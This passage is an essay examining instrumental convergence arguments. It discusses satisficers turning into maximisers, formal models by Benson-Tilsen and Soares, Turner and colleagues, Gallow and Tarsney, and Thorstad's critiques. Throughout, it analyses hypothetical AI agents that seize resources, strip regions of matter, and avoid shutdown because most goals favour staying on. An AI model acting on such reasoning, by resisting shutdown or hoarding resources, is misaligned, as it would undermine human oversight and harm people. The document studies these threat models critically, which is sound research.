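If a satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its target, it could also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self. That may be simpler for a machine that can easily rewrite itself. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have ruled out every variant of this trick. He makes an exception for cases where others would punish an agent for being a maximiser.

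A reader of the post, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine clips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her target. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser, who would hold out for ten, and this raises her expected total to nine.

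Other readers replied that Sally could choose a complete plan before the toss, including "refuse the first offer", and stick to it. She would then act like a maximiser in this game without becoming one. This seems right to me for this game, and it weakens the title's claim that satisficers *want* to become maximisers.

The inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser would be good enough. A satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to prefer the change.

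But a satisficer has no reason to refuse a drastic plan that meets its target, which is the weakness of satisficing. The target determines which plans are acceptable but doesn't rank them, so a plan that bends 32 pieces of wire and a plan that first takes over the power grid can both pass. LessWrong's *Satisficer* page lists Armstrong's March 2015 post "Satisficers' undefined behaviour". A satisficer might also build a maximising helper to do the work, and the helper could carry on after the target was met.

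Small changes in the definition have large effects. If the target applies to the average number of clips, the gamble on 10¹⁰¹ clips meets it, since its average is ten. Capping the count at nine clips before taking the average makes the gamble nearly worthless. Requiring the machine to keep its expected total above the target forever is no better. Armstrong objected that the machine would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, so that no bad news could lower its estimate.

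Current AI models don't seem to have this trouble stopping. Jemal Young, who asked on LessWrong in February 2026 what could give models open-ended goals, says that models trained to be helpful "stop just fine", and that the worry about endlessly reducing uncertainty has no empirical support so far. This is an informal observation, not an experiment, but it suggests that Bostrom's argument about expected-utility maximisers may not describe the systems people actually build. Developers also have a financial reason to build machines that stop, since, as a member of the reading group remarked, nobody would pay the electricity bill for one that never finished optimising.

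### A price on resources and side effects

Designers could instead subtract a cost from the machine's utility for every joule it uses:

*U* = (1 if there are 32 good clips, otherwise 0) − λ × (joules used)

Any λ above zero eventually stops the checking, and a larger λ stops it sooner. The energy penalty also ranks the plan with the bent wire above the plan with the power grid, which a satisficing target does not do. But it doesn't settle whose energy use counts. If the machine builds a helper and the formula ignores the helper's energy use, the plan with the lowest penalty may be to let the helper do everything.

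A penalty on energy use also doesn't account for harm that takes little energy, such as releasing a virus. A penalty on side effects is meant to cover such harm, but it needs a baseline for what the world would have been like otherwise. If the penalty covers every change, no matter who causes it, the machine can reduce its penalty by preventing people from changing anything.

Arbital's article makes an exception to convergence only for a machine that has both a penalty like this and a bounded goal. The 32-clip machine keeps checking if it has no penalty, and a machine with an unbounded goal keeps making clips as long as it gains more from each new clip than it loses in penalties. According to the article, the machine goes back to gathering resources if the engineers get either part wrong.

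Recent work treats resource limits as a normal part of design. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agents as "pursuing goals under bounded resources" and includes deciding to stop as one way an agent allocates those resources. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which is about whole economies rather than one machine's goal, recommends satisficing, caps on data centres' energy use, "compute budgets" and environmental taxes.

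Unlike a penalty for resource use in the utility function, a cap on resources limits what the machine can do without changing its goal, so a machine that would gain from more energy still has a reason to get around the cap. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) treats running out of resources as a state from which an agent can't recover, and considers how the agent's incentives may differ from those of the people it acts for when it faces different limits than they do. A clip maker that will shut down permanently when its budget runs out, perhaps before it makes the 32nd clip, has a reason to build up a reserve.

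### Deadlines

Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Until the milk arrives, hoarding resources or inventing new technology would be irrational, since it would keep you waiting. Afterwards, the agent might wonder whether it brought the right carton, and since late milk is better than none, it would have a reason to check.

The goal "Bring the milk within ten minutes" avoids that problem. Once the ten minutes are up, nothing the agent does can change whether it succeeded, so it gains nothing from further checks, even if they use no resources. The only remaining problem is doubt about the time, because an agent that suspects its clock is fast may think it can still affect the outcome.

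A deadline doesn't limit what the agent does before time runs out. The agent may steal a carton from the neighbours because the shop is further away. For a large task, a deadline can make the agent gather resources faster. If a search would take one computer a million years, an agent with that much time needs only the computer and spare parts, but an agent with one year needs a million computers. Discounting, where an agent prefers earlier results but has no fixed deadline, is a separate question.

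Repeating the task removes most of the protection that a finishable goal provides. A machine that must make 32 paperclips a year for the next 100 billion years needs only 3.2 million tonnes of iron, a cube about 75 metres across. But the Sun will swell into a red giant in roughly five billion years, so the machine would have to leave the Earth or store energy elsewhere long before it ran short of iron.

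## Caring about one region of the universe only

A goal can be limited in space as well as in number. For example, an agent might care only about what happens on its home planet. Such an agent might leave the rest of the universe alone.

Bostrom argues in his 2012 paper that an agent that cares only about what happens on one planet would still have reason to gather matter from elsewhere. That matter has no value to the agent in itself, but the agent could turn it into computers that work out better ways of using what is on the planet. It could also use it to build stronger defences around the planet. Each extra star would help less than the one before, but self-replicating probes make new stars so easy to reach that the expansion "might well continue indefinitely".

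The agent would never run out of things to compute. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and a computer built from all the reachable stars could not list all the ways of arranging them, so a bigger computer could always search for a better arrangement. The agent also would not have to use up anything it values. If its home is the Earth, it can build its probes from Mercury, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan.

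As with the endless checking of 32 paperclips, even a tiny harm or risk to the planet would eventually outweigh the shrinking gains. For example, the probes might alert someone who would otherwise never have noticed the planet.

The home-planet agent would still gather matter on a vast scale, but its goal would also make it stop sooner than a paperclip maximiser. It gains from a galaxy only if something can come back from it, such as energy or the answer to a calculation, and nothing can come back from beyond half the reachable distance. Half the distance encloses an eighth of the volume, so only about 2.5 billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies could ever be useful to this agent. Outposts further out wouldn't work as defences either, because anyone they met would already be too far away to reach the planet.

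### A universe divided into regions

The physicist Frank Tipler thought that people had nothing to fear from AI systems that wanted resources. In his contribution to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), he wrote that these systems would have the entire universe to expand into and would "leave the Earth, and never look back".

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to find out when an agent would leave a region alone. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and they credit the core idea to Benya Fallenstein. They say the theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is useful because it makes the assumptions explicit.

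The universe in the model has *n* regions. At each time step, region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ, and the agent chooses an action *a*ᵢ for each region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the action taken there.

The agent also has a set of resources, *R*(*t*) at time *t*. It assigns a share *R*ᵢ(*t*) to each region and keeps the rest. No resource can go to two regions at once, and the share that a region gets determines which actions the agent can take there. Doing nothing requires no resources, so the agent always has at least one option. Each region then gives back a set of resources, *G*ᵢ, which depends on the share, the action and the state of the region. At the next step the agent has everything it kept plus everything the regions gave back:

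*R*(*t*+1) = [*R*(*t*) − ⋃ *R*ᵢ(*t*)] ∪ ⋃ *G*ᵢ

"Resource" has a broad meaning here. It includes technology, such as a machine that the agent needs to turn ore into steel. The model can also include space travel, if the agent's actions in a distant region have no effect until it has obtained and used up the resources needed for the journey.

The agent's utility is a sum over the regions,

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

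and only the final state of each region counts. A strategy is feasible if the agent has the resources for every action when it needs them. The agent picks a feasible strategy with the highest *U*. If several are equally good, Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave open which one it picks.

They then define four terms:

- The agent is indifferent to region *i* if *U*ᵢ is the same for every state of the region.
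- A null action produces no new resources, so *G*ᵢ ⊆ *R*ᵢ.
- An action preserves resources if the agent gets back at least what it put in, so *G*ᵢ ⊇ *R*ᵢ.
- A cheap lunch is a strategy for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is not null. If it requires no resources at all, it is a free lunch.

A cheap lunch borrows resources with no permanent loss. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and later return it. But panels don't strictly fit their definition, which requires each action to return what it borrowed within one time step. Panels may take years to return the energy, so the example works only if a time step is long enough to include the whole wait. The theorems therefore don't cover ordinary investment, where an agent has less for a while in order to have more later.

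### The lemma and the theorems

The lemma is about an agent with a feasible strategy *b* that takes nothing from region *i*. Suppose there is a cheap lunch in that region that borrows only resources that *b* leaves idle. Let *c* be the strategy of following *b* everywhere else and taking the cheap lunch in region *i*. Then *c* is feasible, and if the agent is indifferent to region *i*,

*U*(*c*) = *U*(*b*)

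The proof goes step by step through time. At the start, the agent has the same resources under both strategies. Whatever it lends to region *i* comes back, perhaps with something extra, so at every later step it has at least as much under *c* as under *b*. It can therefore do everything in the other regions that it would have done under *b*, and those regions end up in the same states. Region *i* may end up in a different state, but the agent is indifferent to what happens there.

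Theorem 1 follows. If *b* is an optimal strategy, then so is *c*, so at least one optimal strategy takes something from the region. This shows only that the agent might take the cheap lunch, since it would do equally well without it.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it must. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Suppose that a cheap lunch in region *i* would supply what the agent needs for a better strategy *b* in the other regions, so that

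*U*(*b*) > *u*

If the agent is indifferent to region *i*, every optimal strategy then includes at least one non-null action there. An agent that takes only null actions in region *i* gets nothing from it, so it can get at most *u* elsewhere, while the strategy with the cheap lunch gets more than *u*.

Theorem 3 extends this to agents that do care about region *i*. Let Δᵢ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If

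*U*(*b*) > *u* + Δᵢ

then every optimal strategy still takes something from the region. The proof assumes the worst about what the cheap lunch does to region *i*:

*U*(*b* with the lunch) ≥ *U*(*b*) + min *U*ᵢ > *u* + Δᵢ + min *U*ᵢ = *u* + max *U*ᵢ

No strategy that takes nothing from region *i* can do better than *u* + max *U*ᵢ, so none of them is optimal.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that rational agents will tend to "seize all available resources" under very general assumptions. Their theorems prove something much weaker, since taking a single lump of coal from a region already counts as a non-null action there. The theorems support the claim that agents pursue resources, but not that they do so on a vast scale.

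### A garden, a mine and a wood

Suppose the universe has three regions: a garden, a mine and a wood. The garden has 20 unfinished statues. Finishing one takes one unit of energy and gives the agent one unit of utility. The agent starts with two units of energy. If it uses one to run a drill in the mine, it gets that unit back plus six more, and the mine is then empty. Burning the wood yields five units and requires none, but the agent can't burn only part of it.

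An agent that cares only about the garden can finish 7 statues without the mine, 8 without the wood, and 13 with both. Theorem 2 applies to each region, so every optimal strategy takes something from both the mine and the wood.

In this table, the number of statues varies, and the agent also gives some value to the wood as long as it is standing. The mine is worth using in every row.

| Unfinished statues | Value of the standing wood | Utility from the mine alone | Utility from the mine and burning the wood | What happens to the wood |
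|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 8 | 13 | The agent burns it |
| 20 | 3 | 11 | 13 | The agent burns it |
| 20 | 6 | 14 | 13 | It stays |
| 10 | 3 | 11 | 10 | It stays |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | Either |

A value of 3 protects the wood when there are 10 statues but not when there are 20, because the agent has more use for the energy when there are more statues. In the last row, the agent doesn't care about the wood but has no reason to burn it, because the mine provides enough energy for all eight statues.

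The last row matters most for an agent that cares about only one region. Every region in the model has a finite number of possible states, so one must be the best. Once the garden is in its best state, more energy is useless, and the condition in Theorem 2 no longer holds.

### Burning bits

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own example, the Bit Universe, the agent takes nearly everything. Each region has *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X is a disordered bit that nobody can use again. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, turning it into an X and gaining a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it gives each region a weight that sets how much the 1s there count.

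Suppose the agent gives no weight to region *h*, where people live, but some weight to every other region. If the other regions start with at least *m* zeros, the agent burns all the bits in *h*, or all but one. If it stopped with two bits in *h* unburnt and a 0 remained elsewhere, it could have burnt one of the two to turn that 0 into a 1. If it stopped there and no zeros remained elsewhere, it must have burnt some bits in the other regions, because *h* had supplied at most *m* − 2 units of energy. It could have burnt the bits left in *h* instead and ended up with more 1s.

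Giving a region some weight does not necessarily protect it. Suppose three regions have one bit each, with the weights and starting values in this table. The agent can improve on doing nothing by burning one bit and using the energy to fix another:

| Action | Region A (weight 1) | Region B (weight 2) | Region C (weight 3) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Burn A's bit to fix C's | X | 0 | 1 | 3 |
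| Burn B's bit to fix C's | 1 | X | 1 | 4 |

The agent's best choice is to burn the bit in region B, even though it cares more about B than about A. The bit in B is a 0, so it is worth nothing now, while the bit in A is already in the state the agent wants. A region's weight measures how much the agent cares about getting its preferred state there. If people live in B and like it as it is, a larger weight may only make the agent more eager to change it.

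The agent burns nearly all of region *h* because it has uses for energy in all the other regions. An agent that cares about only one region doesn't have those uses. Suppose there are ten regions of 100 bits each, and the region it cares about has 60 zeros. It needs 60 units of energy, which it can get by burning 60 of the 900 bits in the other nine regions. Burning more doesn't change its utility, so some optimal strategies burn all 900 bits and others stop at 60.

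Bostrom would expect an agent that cares about only one region to keep gathering resources so that it can calculate better plans or strengthen its defences. But in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent already knows the best strategy, so it has nothing to calculate, and it can prepare for natural dangers only if it knows exactly when they are coming. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest roughly modelling computing power by letting the agent act more often once it has certain resources, but they call such additions ad hoc. Bostrom's home-planet argument therefore depends on uncertainty, which the model leaves out.

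### Does abundance protect a region?

Tipler argued that an agent with the universe to expand into does not need the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, however plentiful resources are elsewhere, to show that an agent would leave the Earth alone one has to show that stripping it as well would use more resources than it yields. They think this is unlikely, since each square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living things. By these figures, burning all the living things on land would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there, so the lasting gain would come from the sunlight.

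Yudkowsky makes a similar reply in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. If a machine surrounded the Sun with solar collectors but left a hole for sunlight to reach the Earth, it would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could otherwise collect. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't necessarily pay.

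These replies work for a paperclip maximiser, which can use every joule. They are weaker for an agent that cares about one region and can get all the energy it needs from a small part of the rest, like the agent that needs 60 bits out of 900. If any more energy is worth nothing to it, a slight disadvantage to taking the Earth could make it leave the Earth alone. It might still take from the Earth, because the Earth's resources would be the easiest for a machine built here to reach, at least at first.

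The theorems also require a "cheap lunch", meaning resources that are worth more than it takes to extract them. Interstellar travel takes energy that an agent may never get back, and taking a region that resists may use up more than the region yields. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the model, includes this condition. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also predict that the agent will trade with people only while it gains more from trade than from force.

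### Knowledge, borders and time

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that an agent would have to be nearly omniscient to find the best strategy, but they argue that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region of its resources, a powerful system that roughly resembles one would very likely do so too, if it could work out how. That seems reasonable when the resources are obvious, but less convincing when an agent can find them only after a long search, because it has to decide whether to search before it knows what it will find.

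They also say that independent regions are not entirely realistic, since nature has no such borders. In the model, nothing the agent does in one region directly changes the state of another, but real collectors around the Sun would darken the Earth. An agent that cared only about the Earth would have to leave a gap in its collectors, though Yudkowsky's figure suggests it would lose very little energy by doing so. It might also have to leave the Moon where it is, because of the tides. So an agent that cares about only one region can have reason to protect parts of its surroundings, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake.

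Some goals also can't be expressed as a sum of separate utilities for each region. One example is wanting two cities to have the same population, because that depends on how the two populations compare.

The agent is outside the universe it acts on, so the model has no natural way to represent the agent's death. Rivals can appear only as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions.

In the model, only the final state counts toward the agent's utility, and any resource the agent doesn't assign to a region is still there at the next step. The agent in the garden can therefore finish each statue as soon as it has the energy, or store all 13 units and finish the statues at the end. Its utility is 13 either way. The agent has a reason to gather resources, but no reason to prefer using them early or late.

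### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, but thinks this is obvious without a theorem. The argument for catastrophe from AI is supposed to cover agents that do care about people, and for them the model shows only that they may move resources from one region to another, as governments routinely do. An argument for catastrophe would have to show that such an agent is likely to take enough to disempower humanity permanently.

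This is a fair criticism of the theorems. Theorem 3 applies only if the agent gains more elsewhere than it could lose in the region, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares have no general argument that this is likely. An agent would leave the Earth alone if it would lose more from ruining the Earth than it could gain from the energy, as the agent with 20 statues does when the wood is worth 6.

Thorstad also points out that the weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the model. Designers could give the human region a large weight, he says, and the agent would then bring resources into it. But in his version of the Bit Universe the agent can burn only 1s, whereas in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's version it can also burn 0s, and their example of a valued region losing its bit depends on burning a 0. A large weight would bring energy into the human region, but the agent would use that energy to make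 1s, whether or not people wanted them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that human preferences are too complicated for an agent's goal to match them by luck. Thorstad correctly replies that nothing in the theorems supports this claim, though the claim may still be true.

Thorstad also describes the agent as adding up its utility over every time step, whereas in the original only the final state counts. In his version, the agent in the garden would have a reason to finish its statues early.

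Thorstad suggests that the agent could estimate the probability γ that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiply the action's utility by γ. If leaving the wood alone has a γ of 1, the agent with 20 statues that gives no value to the wood compares 8 with 13γ, where γ is the estimate for burning the wood. It therefore spares the wood when γ is below about 0.62. If burning the wood yielded 500 units and there were enough statues to use them, the agent would compare 8 with 508γ. It would then burn the wood even if it thought there was a 98 per cent chance that people would call this a catastrophe. Thorstad also suggests that the agent could ignore every action whose γ is below some threshold. This avoids the problem, but it still relies on the agent estimating γ honestly and well.

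In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney argues more generally that results that depend on separate regions and particular rules for producing resources give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. He still thinks the idea of convergence is right in an important respect.

His worry applies to goals as well as to environments. Theorem 2 assumes an agent is indifferent to a region, but it doesn't show how common such agents are. A goal that assigned a random number to every state of every region would almost never give all the states of one region exactly the same number. For most such goals, only Theorem 3 could apply, and whether it did would depend on how much the agent had to gain elsewhere.

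## Goals drawn at random

The regional model leaves open what most goals would lead an agent to do, a question we can ask even without knowing the agent's goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many environments, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open. It is less clear that keeping options open means gathering matter, or that a result about most goals applies to the goals of real machines.

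### Rewards and power

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. A Markov decision process has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action. The current state and action alone determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function *R* represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, which the agent collects for every step it spends there.

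Later rewards count for less. The agent multiplies a reward that is *t* steps away by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. The value of a state *s* is the most that the agent can expect to collect from there if it follows the best possible policy:

*V*(*s*, γ) = max E[*R*(*s*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂) + …], starting from *s*₀ = *s*

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Someone in handcuffs has little of it, whatever he wants to do, and someone with money usually has more. To measure it, they average the value of a state over many reward functions, with two adjustments. They subtract the reward for the state the agent is already in, since the agent can no longer do anything about that. They also rescale the total so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

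POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

This is roughly the average reward per step that an agent could expect if it learned its goal only after being put in state *s*.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with a red door and a blue door. The red door leads to a single end state, which the agent can never leave. The blue door leads to a hall, which leads to three other end states. Every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the agent is so patient that it cares only about where it ends up.

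The highest of the four end-state rewards is equally likely to be in any of the four places, so the blue door is better for three goals out of four. It also gives the agent more power, because the agent can pick the best of three rewards in the hall, which averages 3/4, but has to take the one reward behind the red door, which averages 1/2. If the hall led to 99 end states, the blue door would be better for 99 goals in 100.

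A less patient agent also cares about the reward it collects in the hall on the way. The share of goals that favour the blue door is then 1/2 + γ/4, which falls to 1/2 for an agent that looks only one step ahead.

Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any four numbers, such as 9, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 9 is behind the red door in 6 of them and behind the blue door in 18.

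The proof starts with any arrangement of rewards that makes the red door strictly better, and swaps the reward behind that door with the reward in one particular end state beyond the hall. This puts the best reward behind the blue door, making blue better. Each arrangement that favours red turns into a different one that favours blue, so at least as many arrangements favour blue as red. The same argument works for much more complicated environments, provided that the places where the agent could settle after one choice include a relabelled copy of the places where it could settle after the other. This version covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. Turner and colleagues also prove a version for agents that value later rewards less, but it requires the two sets of options to match step by step, which is a much harder condition to satisfy.

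"Most" is a weak word here, since it means only that blue is strictly better in at least as many arrangements of the rewards as red is. Suppose the four rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so that the agent wants only to avoid one bad ending. Blue is strictly better in the one arrangement out of four that puts the 0 behind the red door. In the other three, the doors tie because the agent can get a reward of 1 through either. The three-to-one margin in the earlier example comes from counting the arrangements in that particular case. Turner and colleagues leave open whether an environment with a million suitable swaps would guarantee a larger majority than an environment with one.

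### From options to resources

Designers often represent shutdown as an end state with nothing beyond it. An agent that stays on can settle into many other states, so staying on is best under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player that runs into a ghost ends up on one "game over" screen, while a player that avoids it could still settle into thousands of other patterns. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the points in the real game.

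The same reasoning can also favour leaving things intact. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room can't undo the damage, whereas one that leaves it whole can still break it later, so most reward functions don't favour breaking it straight away. Dismantling a planet would also rule out many possible futures, unless the agent could rebuild the planet exactly as it was.

The theorems cover only keeping options open. Turner and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that when γ is close to 1, the best policies usually involve gathering resources at the expense of everyone else. Their model has only one agent and does not represent a stock of resources. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

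Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each has complete power over the pizza without having taken power from the others. He thinks power probably becomes a contest when people want different things and won't give way.

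A simple example shows why the conjecture is plausible for random goals. Suppose there are ten star systems, each with ten possible states, and the goal gives a separate random reward to each of the 10¹⁰ combinations. An agent that stays in its home system can choose among only ten of these. The chance that the best combination is one of the ten is one in a billion, so almost every patient agent of this kind would try to gain control of all the systems. Once it had arranged them as it wanted, it would only have reason to keep them that way.

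However, this result comes mostly from how the goals were generated. Giving every combination its own reward produces agents with strong preferences about every star. An agent with a goal such as fetching milk has preferences about one shop and one kitchen, and almost nothing else.

Seeking power can also waste time. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one road leads to three possible destinations and another leads more directly to two of them. With random rewards, the first road gives the agent more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But the second road is the best choice for two goals in three, because it is the quicker way whenever the best destination is one of the two it reaches. An agent sent to fetch milk would take a similar detour if it first spent a century building a fleet.

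The theorems also assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and always finds the best policy. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so under the basic measure, anyone who can buy a ticket counts as able to win. Turner and colleagues offer an alternative measure that counts only the best policies the agent knows how to find. They caution that real tasks rarely meet their assumptions and that they haven't proved superintelligent machines would seek power.

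### Dreamland

Thorstad doubts that these results could support an argument for catastrophe. He says the theorem about shutdown would at best explain why a machine already trying to disempower people would resist being switched off, not why it would try to disempower them in the first place. Having more power in Turner and colleagues' sense just means being better placed to achieve one's goals, which could be to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

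His cleverest objection uses the theorem itself. He imagines designers replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem the agent does better by going in under most reward functions.

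In the corridor example, this would be like adding a green door that leads to 996 ways of counting sheep. There would then be a thousand end states, and for 996 in a thousand random goals, the best end state would be behind the green door.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the argument have two possible answers, both of which weaken it. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally, but then they can no longer rely on counting states, which is what made shutdown look unattractive.

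Thorstad has some sympathy with the answer that the agent would see through the trick, and it seems the better of the two. A defender could add that a real Dreamland has to run on a computer, which has far fewer possible states than the world outside it. The outside world also includes every larger Dreamland that the agent could build. If we count physical states, the outside world offers more possibilities than Dreamland, and an agent that loved counting sheep might want more hardware to count them on.

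But this answer treats every arrangement of atoms as something an agent might care about. Someone who wants to cure cancer doesn't care how the atoms are arranged in a rock on Mars. To predict what an agent will do, we should count two arrangements as different options only if the difference matters to its goal, and we are assuming we don't know which differences do.

### Rearranged goals and actual agents

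Thorstad also objects that we can infer little about a particular agent from what would happen if its goals were rearranged, because an agent acts on the goal it has. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way, even with different parents and a different upbringing.

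Adding more crimes doesn't change this. Suppose Thorstad could also blackmail her, which he values at −150, or murder her, which he values at −500. He now has one decent option and three crimes, just as one door leads to one end state and the other leads to three. A crime gets the highest value in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options, but nobody would conclude from this that Thorstad is three times as likely to commit a crime as to help her.

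Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They note that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad expects an intelligent agent to learn enough about morality to avoid the worst arrangements, even if its training is imperfect.

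He is right that the vote is not a probability. To turn it into one, we would need to know how agents get their goals. But the example of the old lady works because we know that most people grow up not wanting to rob her. We know much less about how reliably training gives machines the goals that people intend. The example therefore shows that the count can mislead, but not that it does for machines.

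### Which choices random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. He assigns each possible history of the world a random number for how well it would satisfy her. The numbers are independent of one another and all have the same expected value, and each is as likely to be above that value as below it. He then works out which choices Sia would be likely to make.

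Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep her desires as they are, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. The biases may also be small. Gallow counts any probability above 1/*N* as a bias, where *N* is the number of options, so if Sia has a thousand options, she is biased towards one that she would choose 0.2 per cent of the time.

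A bias towards having more choices can make an agent more likely to risk death. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same decision again. With at most ten rounds, she has eleven plans: stop at once, stop after one round, and so on, up to playing all ten. If she is equally likely to favour each plan, she has a ten in eleven chance of playing the first round. Her bias against leaving things to chance makes her less likely to play, and Gallow doesn't claim to know which bias would be stronger in general.

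A critic objected that Gallow's conclusion about resources doesn't follow, because none of his decision problems includes an action that, like gathering resources, puts an agent in a better position to act later. Gallow answered that his results apply to every decision. If Sia chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, then for any two plans, she is as likely to prefer one as the other.

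Nearly all the best plans can begin in the same way even if a random goal is as likely to rank any one outcome above another as below it. Suppose a machine on a long row of numbered squares has three moves. Each move can leave it where it is or take it one square left or right. Alternatively, it can use the first move to fit a motor, after which each of its two remaining moves can take it up to ten squares either way. Without the motor it can finish on any of 7 squares, and with the motor on any of 41, including those 7. If its goal gives each square a random value, any one square is as likely to be worth more than another as less, but the best square within reach requires the motor 34 times out of 41, or 83 per cent.

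Gallow's random desires are about whole histories rather than just where things end up, but fitting the motor is still usually the best first move. 27 possible histories start with an ordinary move and 441 start with fitting the motor, so the best history starts with fitting it 94 per cent of the time. This is an example of the bias Gallow describes towards having more choices later.

The result changes if the motor makes each move ten times longer without adding new ones. The machine can then go ten squares left, stay put or go ten squares right. Each of its four first moves, including fitting the motor, leads to nine histories, so there is no bias toward fitting the motor, which is best only one time in four.

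For desires like Sia's, it matters whether resources add options or only replace them. Having more energy usually adds options, since an agent with a full battery can do whatever it could have done with a half-empty one. Gathering resources therefore seems to fit Gallow's bias better than he allows, at least when it doesn't close off many other options. When it does, as when someone gives up a quiet life to become a billionaire, his doubts are reasonable.

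Other readers questioned the assumption that Sia's desires about different histories are unrelated. Someone who would like a world with a thousand paperclips would probably also like one with a thousand and one. If similar outcomes have similar values, a resource that adds many slightly different options is worth less than their number would lead us to expect, and one that gives access to something quite different may be worth more.

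### When one position is more powerful than another

Tarsney examines how far convergence holds in a model that doesn't rely on rewards at every step. His agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events, and cares only about the final outcome. From each position in the tree, the agent can bring about some set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and it has more power when that set is wider.

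He makes only three assumptions about the agent's random goal: no outcome is more likely than another to have a given value, no goal is ruled out in advance, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He then compares pairs of positions in four ways.

| What the stronger position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the weaker one offers, and more | It is more likely to choose the stronger position |
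| Every lottery that the weaker one offers, with room to shift a little probability from any outcome to any other | It is almost certain to choose the stronger position |
| A relabelled copy of every lottery that the weaker one offers, and more | It is at least as likely to choose the stronger position |
| A relabelled copy of every lottery that the weaker one offers, with room to shift a little probability from any outcome to any other | It is more likely to choose the stronger position |

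The proofs for the first two rows are short. An agent that keeps all its old lotteries and gains some new ones can't be worse off, and for some goals it will be better off. If it can also shift probability in any direction, it can shift some from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, so it is better off whatever its goal. It would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain these options.

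All-purpose resources would belong in the second row if they helped with every goal. Tarsney calls this connection more tenuous than those he draws for survival and information, because assuming that resources help with every goal is a considerable idealisation. He also accepts that real choices rarely fit either of the first two rows, since nearly every action rules something out.

In many cases, no ranking is possible. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/9. In another, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others with 1/12.

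| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

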